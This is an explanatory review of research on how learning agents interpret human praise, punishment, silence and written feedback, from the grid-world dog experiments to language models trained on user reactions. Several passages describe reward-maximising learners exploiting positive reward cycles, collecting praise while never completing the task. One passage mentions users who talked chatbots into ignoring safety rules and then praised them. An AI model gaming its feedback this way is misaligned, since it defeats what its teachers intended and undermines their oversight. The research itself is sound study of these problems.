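Knox and colleagues collected preferences from people in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than partial return. Using regret also led to policies that better matched what people wanted. They prove that an unlimited supply of preferences based on regret identifies a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Partial return lacks this guarantee in several situations, including tasks where episodes can differ in length. The human data came from one kind of task in which every action had a predictable result, so they don't show how people judge luck. Buying a winning lottery ticket is a bad decision with a good outcome, and Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the decision or the outcome. The regret model also assumes that the teacher can recognise the best behaviour when she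 sees it, which becomes less likely the less she knows about the task.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people compare clips by regret while the algorithm assumes they compare them by partial return. The learner then estimates the optimal advantage but treats it as reward. This does no harm if the estimate is exact. In the corridor, every step towards the target scores 0 and every step away scores −2, so finishing is still best. But adding the same constant to every step does not change comparisons between clips of equal length, so they cannot be used to detect such an error. If the estimates are 1.5 too high, a step towards the target earns +1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. Stepping away and back then earns 1, so the positive reward cycle returns even though the teacher never gave a number.

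The choice between partial return and regret matters less for chat assistants. Knox and colleagues note that the two models coincide when both clips have the same starting point, run to the end of the task and contain no chance events, as with two complete answers to the same question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites a related 2024 result that the main method for fine-tuning language models with RLHF can be derived from either model. Outside that case, the 2025 paper still reports that regret and a third measure, the change in expected return over the clip, fit human preferences better than partial return. It explains that partial return is still used because it requires only a sum, while regret requires the learner to re-estimate the best achievable value each time its reward function changes. Contrastive preference learning avoids this by training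 the policy directly on the comparisons, without learning a reward function.

The 2025 paper also tries to influence people to judge clips in the way the algorithm assumes. Knox and colleagues had already suggested that training or the wording of the interface could do this. On this view, feedback has no single natural meaning, and a designer can try to settle its meaning before teaching begins.

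Such an agreement would not solve the problem of feedback that changes during training. Teachers who respond to a learner's current policy change their signals as the learner improves, and in RLHF the reward model changes whenever it is trained on new comparisons. The classical guarantee for potential-based shaping assumes fixed potentials. Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change during learning, but both results apply only to hints added to a task reward. Bahrpeyma compares twelve families of methods with changing signals and finds that the relationship between how fast a signal adapts and how stable the learner remains is still unresolved.

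## Evaluative feedback as communication

TAMER and Advise stop a learner from going round in circles for praise by never adding the praise up. The psychologists and computer scientists Ho, Littman, Cushman and Austerweil think the circling is also evidence that people who praise a learner don't mean the praise as something to collect. Suppose parents give a two-year-old candy for using the toilet. The candy works as an incentive if he concludes that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, and as a message if he concludes from the reward that using the toilet was right. The researchers claim that people teach mainly by message, even when they use treats and electric shocks.

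Four premises lead from this claim to a design for a learner:

1. In a task with several steps, messages and incentives call for different feedback.
2. People give the feedback that suits a message.
3. They do so because they expect the learner to interpret it, and not because they are bad at designing incentives.
4. A learner that interprets feedback gets more out of it than one that collects it.

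### A yard with a loop in it

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) compares two learners. The reward-maximising learner chooses the actions that bring the largest discounted total of feedback. The action-feedback learner takes a positive signal to mean that its action matched the teacher's target policy, and a negative signal to mean that it did not. If the task is a single choice, such as which of several levers to press, the two learners behave identically. In a task with several steps, they can behave differently, because correct labels may create a positive reward cycle, a loop of actions with net positive feedback that the reward-maximising learner can repeat.

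The group designed a task with such a cycle. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a yard of three by three tiles. It should follow the path up and then right to the house in the top right corner, without stepping on the four garden tiles at the bottom right. But it can also walk up two tiles, right one, down two through the garden and left to where it started. A teacher who labels every step correctly approves of the three steps on the path, disapproves of the two in the garden and approves of the step out of it. Each loop therefore earns four approvals and two disapprovals. An action-feedback learner ignores this total and goes to the house, while a reward-maximising learner that values later rewards enough keeps walking the loop.

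A teacher using incentives can remove the loop by rewarding only arrival at the house and punishing steps into the garden or back along the path. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) simulated such a teacher in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* and found that she could train every learner they tried, including those that treat feedback as labels. Well-designed incentives can therefore teach both kinds of learner, whereas correct labels mislead a reward maximiser.

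### What people gave the dogs

The 2019 paper extends the two experiments of 2015. Online workers trained the dogs with a slider that ran from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). In the first experiment, each person judged 24 moves by 24 different dogs. These covered every possible step in the yard, so the researchers could work out what feedback any route would have received. In later experiments, each person trained a single dog over several "game days". The researchers had fixed its behaviour in advance, and near the end it walked the six-step loop.

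| People | What they trained | What they gave |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 24 dogs, one move each | The six-step loop earned +1.20 on average, and 36 people created at least one exploitable loop |
| 80 | The same, with only physical or only spoken feedback | 36 of 40 created a loop with physical feedback, and 35 of 40 with spoken feedback |
| 37 | One dog that improved, then performed perfectly for 2 days | The loop earned +0.67 on average and was positive for 24 people |
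| 41 | One dog that improved, then performed perfectly for 7 days | The loop earned +0.19 on average, not reliably above zero |

A biscuit looks like payment and "good dog" looks like a remark, so the group ran the version with 80 people to test whether participants would use the two differently, and found that they did not.

The last row is less favourable to the claim. Praise for correct steps on the path faded as the dog kept performing well, but it was still clearly positive after a week without mistakes. If the teacher were simply labelling actions, her praise would not fade. COACH's interpretation of feedback as advantage predicts the decline, but it also predicts that praise will fall to zero.

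Not everyone used feedback to label actions. Ho and colleagues sorted the 39 participants in the first experiment by feedback pattern and found that 15 praised correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 praised the dog for being anywhere on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. Neither model predicted this second pattern, which the group calls state training. It creates an even easier loop, since the dog can collect praise by walking back and forth. It could also mislead a learner that treats praise as a label, because both directions along the path would appear correct. The experiments therefore show that people seldom give feedback that suits a reward maximiser, but they don't show that everyone uses praise to convey the same thing.

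### Messages or badly designed incentives

A teacher could create a loop by accident while trying to set incentives. She might assume, for example, that dogs don't look ahead. The participants didn't seem to assume this, as 35 of the 39 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. But they might still have failed to notice the loop, since they never saw a dog exploit it.

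Three further experiments, with 180 people each, exposed participants to the loop, this time using learners that responded to their feedback. Of the six learning algorithms, four maximised reward and two used the feedback to infer the teacher's target policy. Participants had ten game days of up to ten steps each. The learner sometimes acted at random in one version and never in another. In the third, it was presented as a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom along a wooden floor without walking on the white carpet.

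People had little trouble teaching the whole task to the learners that inferred a policy. The reward maximisers learned to stay on the path, but they tended to collect praise there without going in to finish the task. Participants did not reduce their praise for steps along the path any more for learners that exploited it than for learners that did not. In the first of the three experiments, they gave slightly more praise to the algorithms that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. Among the reward maximisers, the better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the worse people did at teaching it.

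This is hard to explain if people design incentives and adjust the ones that fail, but easier if people try to set incentives and cannot see what has gone wrong. Ho and colleagues themselves note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create positive reward cycles by mistake. Someone who keeps repeating a message the learner has misunderstood behaves much like someone who keeps offering a badly designed incentive, so the third premise needs other evidence.

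Some of the evidence comes from harmless punishments. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found in four experiments that people expect harmless punishments to work as well as harmful ones, provided they communicate something, and in some situations prefer them. If people thought punishment worked only by doing harm, they would expect harmless punishments to have no effect. Participants also looked for the message in a punishment and expected people to learn more from it when the message was easy to infer. These results bear more directly on what teachers have in mind than the reward cycles do, but they don't show how well harmless punishments actually work.

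The meaning of a punishment also depends on who gives it. MIT's *Learning from punishment* describes experiments in which people judged an authority in an imaginary society before and after it punished someone. They rated how much the authority cared about justice, how selfish and biased it was, and how wrong the punished act was. Their initial beliefs about the authority and the act affected how much the punishment changed their minds. A learner that works the same way would need a model of its teacher as well as a record of her signals.

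### Praise for something that has not happened yet

A reward normally follows the behaviour it is meant to strengthen. *Experiments in socially guided machine learning* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal) reports that people teaching a simulated robot a task used the reward channel for guidance as well as feedback. Someone who presses "good" as a kitchen robot turns towards the flour may be telling it what to do next rather than judging what it has done.

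A learner that treats all praise as feedback on past actions will misinterpret praise meant to encourage a future one. Suppose the robot in the corridor has just stepped the wrong way, from cell 3 to cell 2, and then turns to face right. The teacher presses "good" to encourage the step it seems about to take. TAMER, Advise and COACH would all credit the wrong step it has already taken.

*Sophie's Kitchen*, the MIT Media Lab's summary of the project, reports that people gave more positive than negative feedback and changed how they rewarded the robot as they came to understand it. The researchers concluded that a learner should make its thinking visible, for example by looking at the object it intends to use next. A learner designed around these habits learned faster. The study supports the idea that people use a reward button to communicate with the learner, although it also shows that they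 can press the same button either to judge what the learner has done or to guide what it does next.

### What the learner gains

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that learners who treat praise only as a reward should stop behaving well when the praise stops. In their example, a man whose mentor praised his short, clear sentences keeps writing them after she stops reading his work. Ordinary reward learning predicts that he would lose interest, just as an animal stops using a path that no longer leads to food. But if the praise taught him something about good writing, her absence gives him no reason to change his mind. Similarly, once the teacher has left the corridor, a robot that treats presses as rewards and continues to learn will find that stepping right no longer brings any, while one that used the presses as evidence will still believe that the target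 is in cell 4.

To use a signal as evidence, the learner needs to know how likely the teacher would be to send it under each possible goal. Let $g$ be a task hypothesis, $P(g)$ the learner's belief in it beforehand, and $f$ the teacher's signal after action $a$ in state $s$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(g \mid f, s, a) = \frac{P(f \mid s, a, g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(f \mid s, a, g')\,P(g')}$$

The term $P(f \mid s, a, g)$ is the learner's model of the teacher. Ho and colleagues used the same rule in their action-signalling learners, but over target policies instead of goals.

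### Learning from silence

Silence is a signal too if the teacher is more likely to be silent after some moves than after others. Suppose she says "no" after 70% of wrong moves and "yes" after 20% of right ones, and never confuses the two. She is then silent after 30% of wrong moves and 80% of right ones. If a move was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, her silence raises the probability that it was right to

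$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.3} \approx 0.73$$

A learner can choose better if it treats the teacher's silence as information. Suppose exactly one of two moves is right. The learner tries one at random, the teacher responds or stays silent, and the learner chooses again. She responds 45% of the time, and her response reveals which move is right. A learner that ignores silence has to guess the other 55% of the time, so it chooses correctly 72.5% of the time overall, compared with 85% for a learner that repeats its first move when she is silent.

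A learner that reasons about goals can also use silence to learn about places where it has never received a signal. Suppose the robot in the corridor considers all five cells equally likely to be the target, steps from cell 2 to cell 3 and hears nothing. The probability rises to about 27% for each of cells 3, 4 and 5, and falls to 10% for each of cells 1 and 2. If the episode doesn't end in cell 3, the robot now has reason to continue right, although nobody has responded to anything it did there. A method like Advise, which keeps a separate count for each action in each state, would have learned only about cell 2.

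This kind of generalisation depends on starting with the right set of hypotheses. One action-signalling learner in the 2019 experiments considered all 2,592 possible policies. Another considered only the 398 that would be best if each tile were worth +1, 0 or −1 in itself. People taught the first learner faster, even though it considered more policies. The second tended to start by assuming that the path tiles were rewarding in themselves, and it had to learn that only the house was.

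Loftin and colleagues built an algorithm, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), to learn from silence in this way. It uses one rate of silence for correct actions, another for incorrect ones, and a probability that the teacher misjudges the action. If the teacher in the example misjudges one move in ten, she is silent after 75% of right moves and 35% of wrong ones, so silence raises the probability that a move was right only to 0.68. The basic algorithm is given the two silence rates, while an extension called I-SABL estimates them for each teacher as it learns the task.

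The benefit disappears if the two rates are equal. In *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, Ho gives his action-feedback learner a simpler model in which the teacher is silent with the same probability $\lambda$ whether the action was right or wrong. This probability then cancels out of Bayes' rule, so the learner learns nothing from silence.

### The assistance game when one player can only send messages

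Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game, is a game in which a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows. A solution specifies how each player should behave given the other's behaviour. The person therefore has a reason to act in ways that reveal the reward, and the robot has a reason to interpret her actions.

In the full game, the human may have to choose between an efficient action and an informative one, as in the coffee example. A teacher who can only send messages doesn't face this conflict, because her messages change only the robot's beliefs. Their value is how much they improve the robot's later choices. In the choice between two moves, that value was the increase in the robot's chance of choosing correctly, from 50% to 85%. The teacher only has to weigh this improvement against the time and attention a message takes.

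When the teacher can only send messages, the meaning of each message is also arbitrary. The teacher and robot would do equally well if both swapped "yes" and "no". Ordinary praise and punishment are less interchangeable. Ho and colleagues point out that a reward can probably signal a correct action only because rewards are already pleasant. Their two accounts of feedback are therefore compatible, and people may mix them.

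Solving an assistance game is difficult because the robot has to plan while uncertain about the goal and about how the person will behave. Earlier work mostly used small grids, about ten or fewer reward parameters, and artificial goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends the approach to an environment with about $10^{400}$ possible goals, which is evidence that a learner can reason about a hidden goal even when there are too many candidates to list. However, the person in this game can also act in the environment, so the assistant can learn from her actions as well. The result therefore doesn't show how well the method would work if she could only comment.

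### Crediting the teacher with too much design

A learner that looks for the intention behind a signal may find one that isn't there. Suppose the teacher in the silence example has left the room. A robot that still assumes she is watching becomes 73% sure of its first move. If it repeats the move ten times without hearing anything, it becomes more than 99.99% sure, although the silence contains no information.

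Milli and Dragan examine this risk in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, using demonstrations. In one example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass by watching a person choose a route. It already knows that it may walk on the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a person who is only trying to get somewhere is equally likely to take either route, while a person who is trying to teach the robot always takes the grass. If the grass is forbidden, both stay on the pavement.

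Suppose the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot assumes she was only trying to get somewhere and concludes that the grass is forbidden with probability 2/3. A pragmatic robot assumes she would have used the grass to show it was allowed, so it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. The literal robot is more cautious than it needs to be if she was teaching, but the pragmatic robot may be certain of something false if she wasn't.

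Milli and Dragan prove that the pragmatic robot's mistake is never the less costly of the two, in any game where both players have the same payoff. Let $U$ be the payoff that a pair achieves. Its first subscript is T if the person teaches and N if she does not, and its second is P for a pragmatic robot and L for a literal one. Then

$$U_{TP} \ge U_{TL} \ge U_{NL} \ge U_{NP}$$

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best possible response to the person it assumes. The middle one holds if teaching a literal robot never makes things worse than not teaching it. A literal robot with a person who teaches therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a person who doesn't. The best pair is still the pragmatic robot with a person who teaches. On this result alone, the choice between the two robots depends on how likely people are to teach deliberately.

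The experimental data favour the literal robot more strongly. In the experiment, 60 people walked through grids with tiles of three colours, each of which could be safe or lose them two points. Some participants earned points only for themselves. The rest knew that another person would learn from their route, and they received that person's points as a bonus. The robot had to infer which colours were safe. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, it did slightly worse than the literal robot even with people who were trying to teach, although this difference was not significant. One possible explanation is that people vary in how deliberately they teach, which hurts the pragmatic robot more, and Milli and Dragan found some support for this.

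The learner can also learn its model of the teacher, as I-SABL does for silence. But when Milli and Dragan had the robot estimate how deliberately each person was teaching, its inferences did not improve. They also found that a model that predicts people's behaviour better can lead the robot to worse conclusions about what they want.

The silence example shows how this can happen. The teacher is silent after 80% of right moves and 30% of wrong ones. In one model of her, both figures are 55%, and in another they are 40% and 15%. If right and wrong moves are equally common, the first model predicts her silences better on average, but a robot that uses it learns nothing from them. The second model badly underestimates how often she is silent, but it gives the correct probability of 0.73 that a move was right when she is silent, because the inference depends only on the ratio of the two figures.

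The evidence against the reply may not fully apply to praise and blame. The 60 participants gave neither, and a teacher's habits of silence can be described by two rates, whereas a demonstrated route reflects many decisions. Milli and Dragan also suggest that a simpler robot may be easier for people to understand, and that they may teach it better as a result.

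## Teaching in words: instructions, descriptions and comments

A teacher who can use words can tell the learner what she is reacting to, which it would otherwise have to work out from her praise, criticism or silence. Because she can say several kinds of thing, the learner also has to recognise which kind it has heard. Suppose the robot in the corridor has just stepped the wrong way, from cell 3 to cell 2.

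| Type of signal | What the teacher might say | Where the target could be |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Go right." | To the right of cell 2 |
| Description | "You moved one cell to the left." | Anywhere |
| Evaluation | "That was wrong." | To the right of cell 2 |
| Explanation | "That was wrong, because now you're two cells away." | Cell 4 |
| Statement of the goal | "The target is cell 4." | Cell 4 |

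The description tells the robot nothing about the target, but it can teach a robot that knows no English what "left" means.

### Bits and ambiguity

Information theory measures a message in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. If all five cells are equally likely, naming the target conveys $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, while a yes/no answer conveys at most 1 bit. Two yes/no answers have only four possible outcomes, too few to distinguish five cells, so the robot needs at least three answers in the worst case.

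Three yes-or-no answers are enough to find the target if the robot can choose its questions freely. It can ask whether the target is in cell 1 or 2, and then keep splitting the remaining cells, which takes 2.4 answers on average. But a teacher who only judges steps can only tell the robot about the steps it takes. To find out whether the target is in cell 4 or cell 5, the robot has to go there. If the teacher gives the wrong verdict one time in ten, each verdict conveys at most 0.53 bits.

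A richer signal can be misunderstood in more ways. "The fourth cell" means cell 4 if the robot counts from the left and cell 2 if it counts from the right. If the robot considers both equally likely, the phrase still conveys 1.3 bits, more than a yes/no answer. If the teacher means cell 4 but the robot is sure it should count from the right, it walks to cell 2.

Sometimes the ambiguity makes a remark uninformative. Suppose the teacher says "right" after the robot steps from cell 3 to cell 2. She may be praising the step or telling the robot to go right next. If half of her remarks judge the last step and half direct the next one, she is equally likely to say "right" whether the target is in cell 1, 4 or 5. The robot therefore learns nothing about the target from the word, although both of them understand it.

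### From a sentence to a belief about rewards

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), one person taught another in free text. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a field of 20 coloured shapes and collect some of them. The teacher could see what each shape was worth, from −10 to 10, but could only send chat messages after the robot had stopped. The 104 pairs each played ten rounds, with a new layout every round.

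Teachers evaluated what the learner had done in 63% of rounds ("good job"), described what was valuable in 34% ("pink squares are good"), and named a better action in only 6% ("top left would have been better"). Sumers and colleagues call the second kind descriptive feedback, but it describes the goal, not the learner's behaviour. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move to evaluations as the learner improved.

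They then built a learner that handles a message in four steps:

1. A classifier decides whether the message evaluates, describes or names an action.
2. The learner works out which objects the message is about. For "good job", these are the objects it has just collected. For "top left would have been better", they are the objects in that corner, and for "pink squares are good", they are the pink squares.
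3. A standard program for detecting sentiment scores the tone of the message between −30 and 30.
4. The learner adjusts its beliefs about what the objects are worth until they explain the tone.

The fourth step is a linear regression. Let $w$ list the unknown worth of each kind of object, let $f$ give each kind's share of what the message is about, and let $\zeta$ be the tone. The learner assumes that

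$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(f^{\top} w,\ \sigma^2)$$

so the tone should equal the average worth of the objects in question, apart from noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.5$. Before the first message, it expects each kind of object to be worth 0, with a standard deviation of 5.

Suppose the teacher writes that light-blue squares are "high valued", which scores +13. The learner's estimate for blue squares rises to 12.7, and its standard deviation shrinks to 0.7. Now suppose that instead the robot collects one blue square and one yellow circle, and she writes "keep it up excellent", which scores +17. Both estimates rise to 16.3, but the standard deviation of each is still 3.6. The learner is sure of the average and unsure how to divide it. If she later writes that yellow circles are bad, it will lower its estimate for them and raise the one for blue squares, since something must have earned the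 praise. (The estimates overshoot the true maximum of 10, but multiplying them all by the same factor wouldn't change which objects look best.)

This is the literal learner. A pragmatic version adds two assumptions about how people talk. It treats a message that mentions something without any detectable tone, such as "pink circles", as mild approval, and it lowers its estimates for anything the teacher leaves out. The third learner is a small neural network, trained on the games between people, that predicts the values directly from the message and the robot's behaviour.

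Another 148 people each taught one of the three learners live. The literal learner averaged 34.7% of the best possible score, the network 35.0% and the pragmatic learner 42.8%. The gap of about 8 points between the pragmatic and literal learners was statistically reliable. Human learners had averaged 44.3%, but they could also see their score after every round, which the programs could not. These results favor pragmatic learners more than the experiments with demonstrated routes did, perhaps because these two assumptions concern ordinary habits of speech and don't require the teacher to plan a lesson.

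The researchers also trained the pragmatic learner on one type of message at a time and tested it on 100 new layouts. It scored 58% with descriptions, 50% with evaluations and 32% with named actions. A description of pink squares holds in every layout, while "top left" refers to a mix of objects that happened to be together in one layout.

The researchers did much of the interpretation before any learning started. They wrote the lists of words for each colour and shape, and every preference a teacher could have was about colours and shapes. If a teacher had clearly said that the robot should avoid the edge of the field, the learner could not have represented that preference. Mirsky and colleagues argue that a system should recognise when its representation cannot express what a person is trying to teach.

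### Learning from descriptions of behaviour

A learner can learn to follow requests from descriptions of what it did, even though these descriptions contain no judgment or instruction. In *Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021), the learner starts out understanding no language. Suppose the teacher asks a robot to go to cell 4. It wanders to cell 2, and she says that it went to cell 2. The robot has failed, but it now has a correct example of how to carry out a different request, "go to cell 2". It stores her sentence with the route it took and trains itself to produce that route when it hears that sentence.

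A robot can also apply what it learns from part of a description to other instructions. If it fails to reach the kitchen and the teacher describes what it did as "turn right, walk to the bedroom", it can still learn what "turn right" means. Learning from descriptions requires the teacher to describe behaviour in roughly the words she would use to request it.

The learner also has to behave in ways worth describing, because if it acts at random, it will collect descriptions of pointless wandering. Nguyen and colleagues therefore have it take about half of its behaviour at first from a stock of sensible but unlabelled examples, such as routes that avoid collisions and don't go in circles. As training proceeds, it relies more on its own attempts to carry out the request. It learned almost nothing without the stock. When it used only the stock, its success rate on one of the two test tasks fell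 from 88% to 56%, because many of the descriptions had little to do with what people asked for.

Nguyen and colleagues compared descriptions with demonstrations of the correct actions and with a reward for success at the end of each attempt. They used two tasks, following directions through photographed houses and editing words by writing regular expressions, a compact code for patterns in text.

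| | Descriptions | Demonstrations | Reward for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at navigation | 31.9% | 32.0% | 20.5% |
| Success at word editing | 89% | 93% | 0% |
| Signals needed to reach 30% at navigation | 406,000 | 45,000 | Never reached |
| Signals needed to reach 85% at word editing | 573,000 | 118,000 | Never reached |

Learning from descriptions worked nearly as well as learning from demonstrations, even though the teacher giving the descriptions could not have written a regular expression. But no person could supply half a million descriptions. The teachers were programs trained on requests that people had written, so the experiment is evidence of how much information descriptions contain, but not of how well people could teach with them.

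Ambiguity arose even here. If the learner turns "embolden" into "emboldec", a teacher who sees only the two words may say that the learner replaced every n with c, or that it replaced the last letter with c. The description that doesn't match the learner's code would teach it a false meaning. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the problem by showing the teacher what the same code did to several words. If the code also turns "now" into "cow", it cannot be replacing the last letter.

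### Reading approval in the next message

Language models already understand language, so a user can teach one in words from the start. She may even teach it unintentionally, because people react to an answer in their next message. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could improve from these reactions alone.

They used a game in which a person and a model both see ten tangrams, abstract figures that might look like a bat to one person and a spaceship to another. Only the person knows which three to five of them are targets, but the person can only write messages, and only the model can select or deselect figures. The pair has 20 turns to select exactly the targets.

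The researchers used IDEFICS2-8B, a model that handles both text and images, and prepared it with 25 games between people. After each round of games, the original version of the same model reread the conversations and labelled the person's message after each selection as positive or negative feedback. In the prompt, the researchers explained that corrections and words such as "no" or "undo" often signal negative feedback, while "good", "okay" or moving on signals approval. They instructed the model to label neutral messages as negative. They then discarded the selections that had not earned approval, retrained the playing model to repeat the rest, and had it play with people again.

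Over six rounds, the share of games the model won rose from 31% to 82%, and the average game shrank from 8.9 turns to 6.7. In the last round the researchers also brought back the untrained model, which won only 33% of its games, so the improvement did not come mainly from players getting better at describing tangrams. The trained model still did worse than human pairs, who won every game.

Interpreting a person's reaction was much easier than playing the game. A model that lost two-thirds of its games could still detect whether a person was satisfied, and when it reported approval, the person had been satisfied or neutral more than 90% of the time. This is plausible because a phrase like "not again" means much the same in any task.

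Chen and colleagues tried two methods that also trained the model to avoid selections people had rejected, and both did worse than training on approval alone. An approval identifies a good selection, but ten figures allow 1,024 different selections, and a rejection rules out only one of them.

### Using the words as well as the verdict

A correction such as "not the bat, the one with the long neck" rejects one object and describes the right one, but the method by Chen and colleagues uses only the rejection. The system in *From Memory to Skills* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the correction. It reduces a user's comments to a single score, but without retraining the model, it also adds her explicit corrections to its stored guidance and shows the model the resulting advice on the next turn.

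Other recent methods use the content of a comment to train the model. A language model can often fix its answer after reading a complaint, so these methods try to make its first answer as good as the corrected one. For example, in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model answers, receives a written comment and answers again. Training then moves its first answers towards its second ones.

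Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, developed a method that doesn't need a second answer. It measures how a comment changes the probability the model assigns to the answer it has already given. They developed it for feedback such as error messages from faulty code, and Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, applied it to ordinary conversations.

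A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one, and it gives every possible next token a probability. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y_i$ the $i$-th token of the answer, $y_{<i}$ the tokens before it and $o$ the user's next message. The method computes

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

The denominator is the probability the model gave the token when it wrote the answer. The numerator is the probability it gives the same token when the user's next message is added to the prompt. If the message makes the token less likely, $A_i$ is negative and training suppresses the token. Training uses $A_i$ as an advantage, just as COACH uses the teacher's button press, but with a separate value for every token.

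In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet. The model answers YES and adds that water is wet, and the user complains that she had asked for only YES or NO. Suppose the model gave the comma after YES a probability of 0.6 before reading the complaint and 0.03 after. Then $A_i = \log(0.03/0.6) \approx -3$, which strongly discourages the model from continuing after the answer. The probability of YES hardly changes, so $A_i$ is close to zero for that token, whereas a thumbs-down would have penalised both tokens.

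Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations with chatbots, selected because users had expressed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. It also gained 0.8 to 2.5 points in creative writing, general knowledge, mathematics and coding, and following precise instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 in mathematics and coding. When trained on a random sample of conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 in mathematics and coding.

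The effect was much larger when the model adapted to one user. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, the judge preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85% of the time. When the user's preference reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new one. But another language model played the user and judged the results, and simulated users probably state their wishes more consistently than people do.

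Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had less success with conversations from the same source. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to replace ones that users had criticised, either with or without seeing the criticism, and trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, models trained on answers written with the criticism scored higher than those trained on answers written without it, at 6.9 against 6.4 out of 10 for Vicuna and 6.3 against 5.8 for Mistral. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, they scored lower, at 23 against 28 for Vicuna and 32 against 52 for Mistral.

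Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess unspoken wishes may make it follow clear requests less closely. The two studies used different models, training methods and tests, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that users' comments contain useful information, but how much the learner gains depends heavily on how it extracts that information.

### What a shared language leaves open

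A learner can misinterpret a teacher even when they speak the same language. Two researchers in Liu's group independently sorted users' messages into five types of feedback and "no feedback". Their agreement was 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though they had the whole conversation and understood every word. GPT-4o-mini matched the human labels only 49% of the time on the same task.

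A plain "no" can be ambiguous. The robot in the corridor starts in cell 2, announces that it is going to cell 5 and steps right to cell 3. The episode doesn't end, so the target must be cell 1, 4 or 5. The teacher says "no". If she is rejecting the step, the target is cell 1. If she is rejecting the plan, it could be cell 1 or cell 4. A robot that considers both readings equally likely gives cell 1 a probability of 2/3 and turns round. But the target is cell 4, and she only meant that the robot should not go as far as cell 5.

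Systems that learn from conversations usually assume an answer to this question. Liu and colleagues treat all feedback as a comment on the latest answer, though they acknowledge that a user may want to revise an earlier one. In the method by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a "no" changes the probabilities of the answer just before it, even if the user is objecting to a mistake from five messages earlier. A learner could ask which answer the teacher means, and Mirsky and colleagues count knowing when to ask as part of understanding people. Asking takes some of the teacher's time, but in the corridor it would keep the robot from walking in the wrong direction.

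A changed request can also look like a correction. In another of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, a user reads a draft email and asks for a formal, professional version. The method then penalises words such as "Hey" and "Quick", and the model learns to write work emails more formally. That is right if the user wanted a formal email from the start. But if she had asked for a friendly note to a teammate and then needed another version for her manager, the first draft was what she asked for, and the model learns to write the next friendly note too formally.

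The user who wanted only YES or NO was correcting the model, because she had stated that condition in her first message. A user who asks for a formal tone after seeing the answer is adding a condition. Comparing the new message with the original request would separate some corrections from additions, but not when the user wanted a formal tone from the start and forgot to say so. The classification Liu and colleagues use doesn't make this distinction, and it counts a request for missing information as negative feedback. One user in their data wrote "Good answer" and asked the model to continue from step 17. Their rules would allow this message to be labelled positive or negative.

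Politeness causes the opposite error. In the tangram game, a player who moves on to the next figure is probably satisfied, because she can't win while the selection is wrong. But a disappointed user of a chat assistant can write "okay, thanks" and look for the answer elsewhere. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that their method mostly ignores unrelated follow-ups but sometimes treats a change of subject as weak approval. As with silence, such a message is evidence of satisfaction only to the extent that satisfied users send it more often than disappointed ones, and that ratio will differ between a game and a help desk.

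Even sincere praise may be meant to guide the next answer rather than to judge the last one. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users had talked a model into ignoring its safety rules, and they praised it to encourage it to go further. People used praise in a similar way when they gave the kitchen robot a "good" before it had done anything. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot by itself distinguish such users from honest ones.

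## Learning the task and the meaning of the signals together

Some teachers and learners share no language. Grizou (2019), in *An intriguing AI paradigm*, asks whether someone who knows neither chess nor French could learn chess from a person speaking French. The learner could work out what the words mean if he knew the rules, or learn the rules if he knew French. Since he knows neither, he has to understand the signals to learn the task, but has to know the task to learn what the signals mean.

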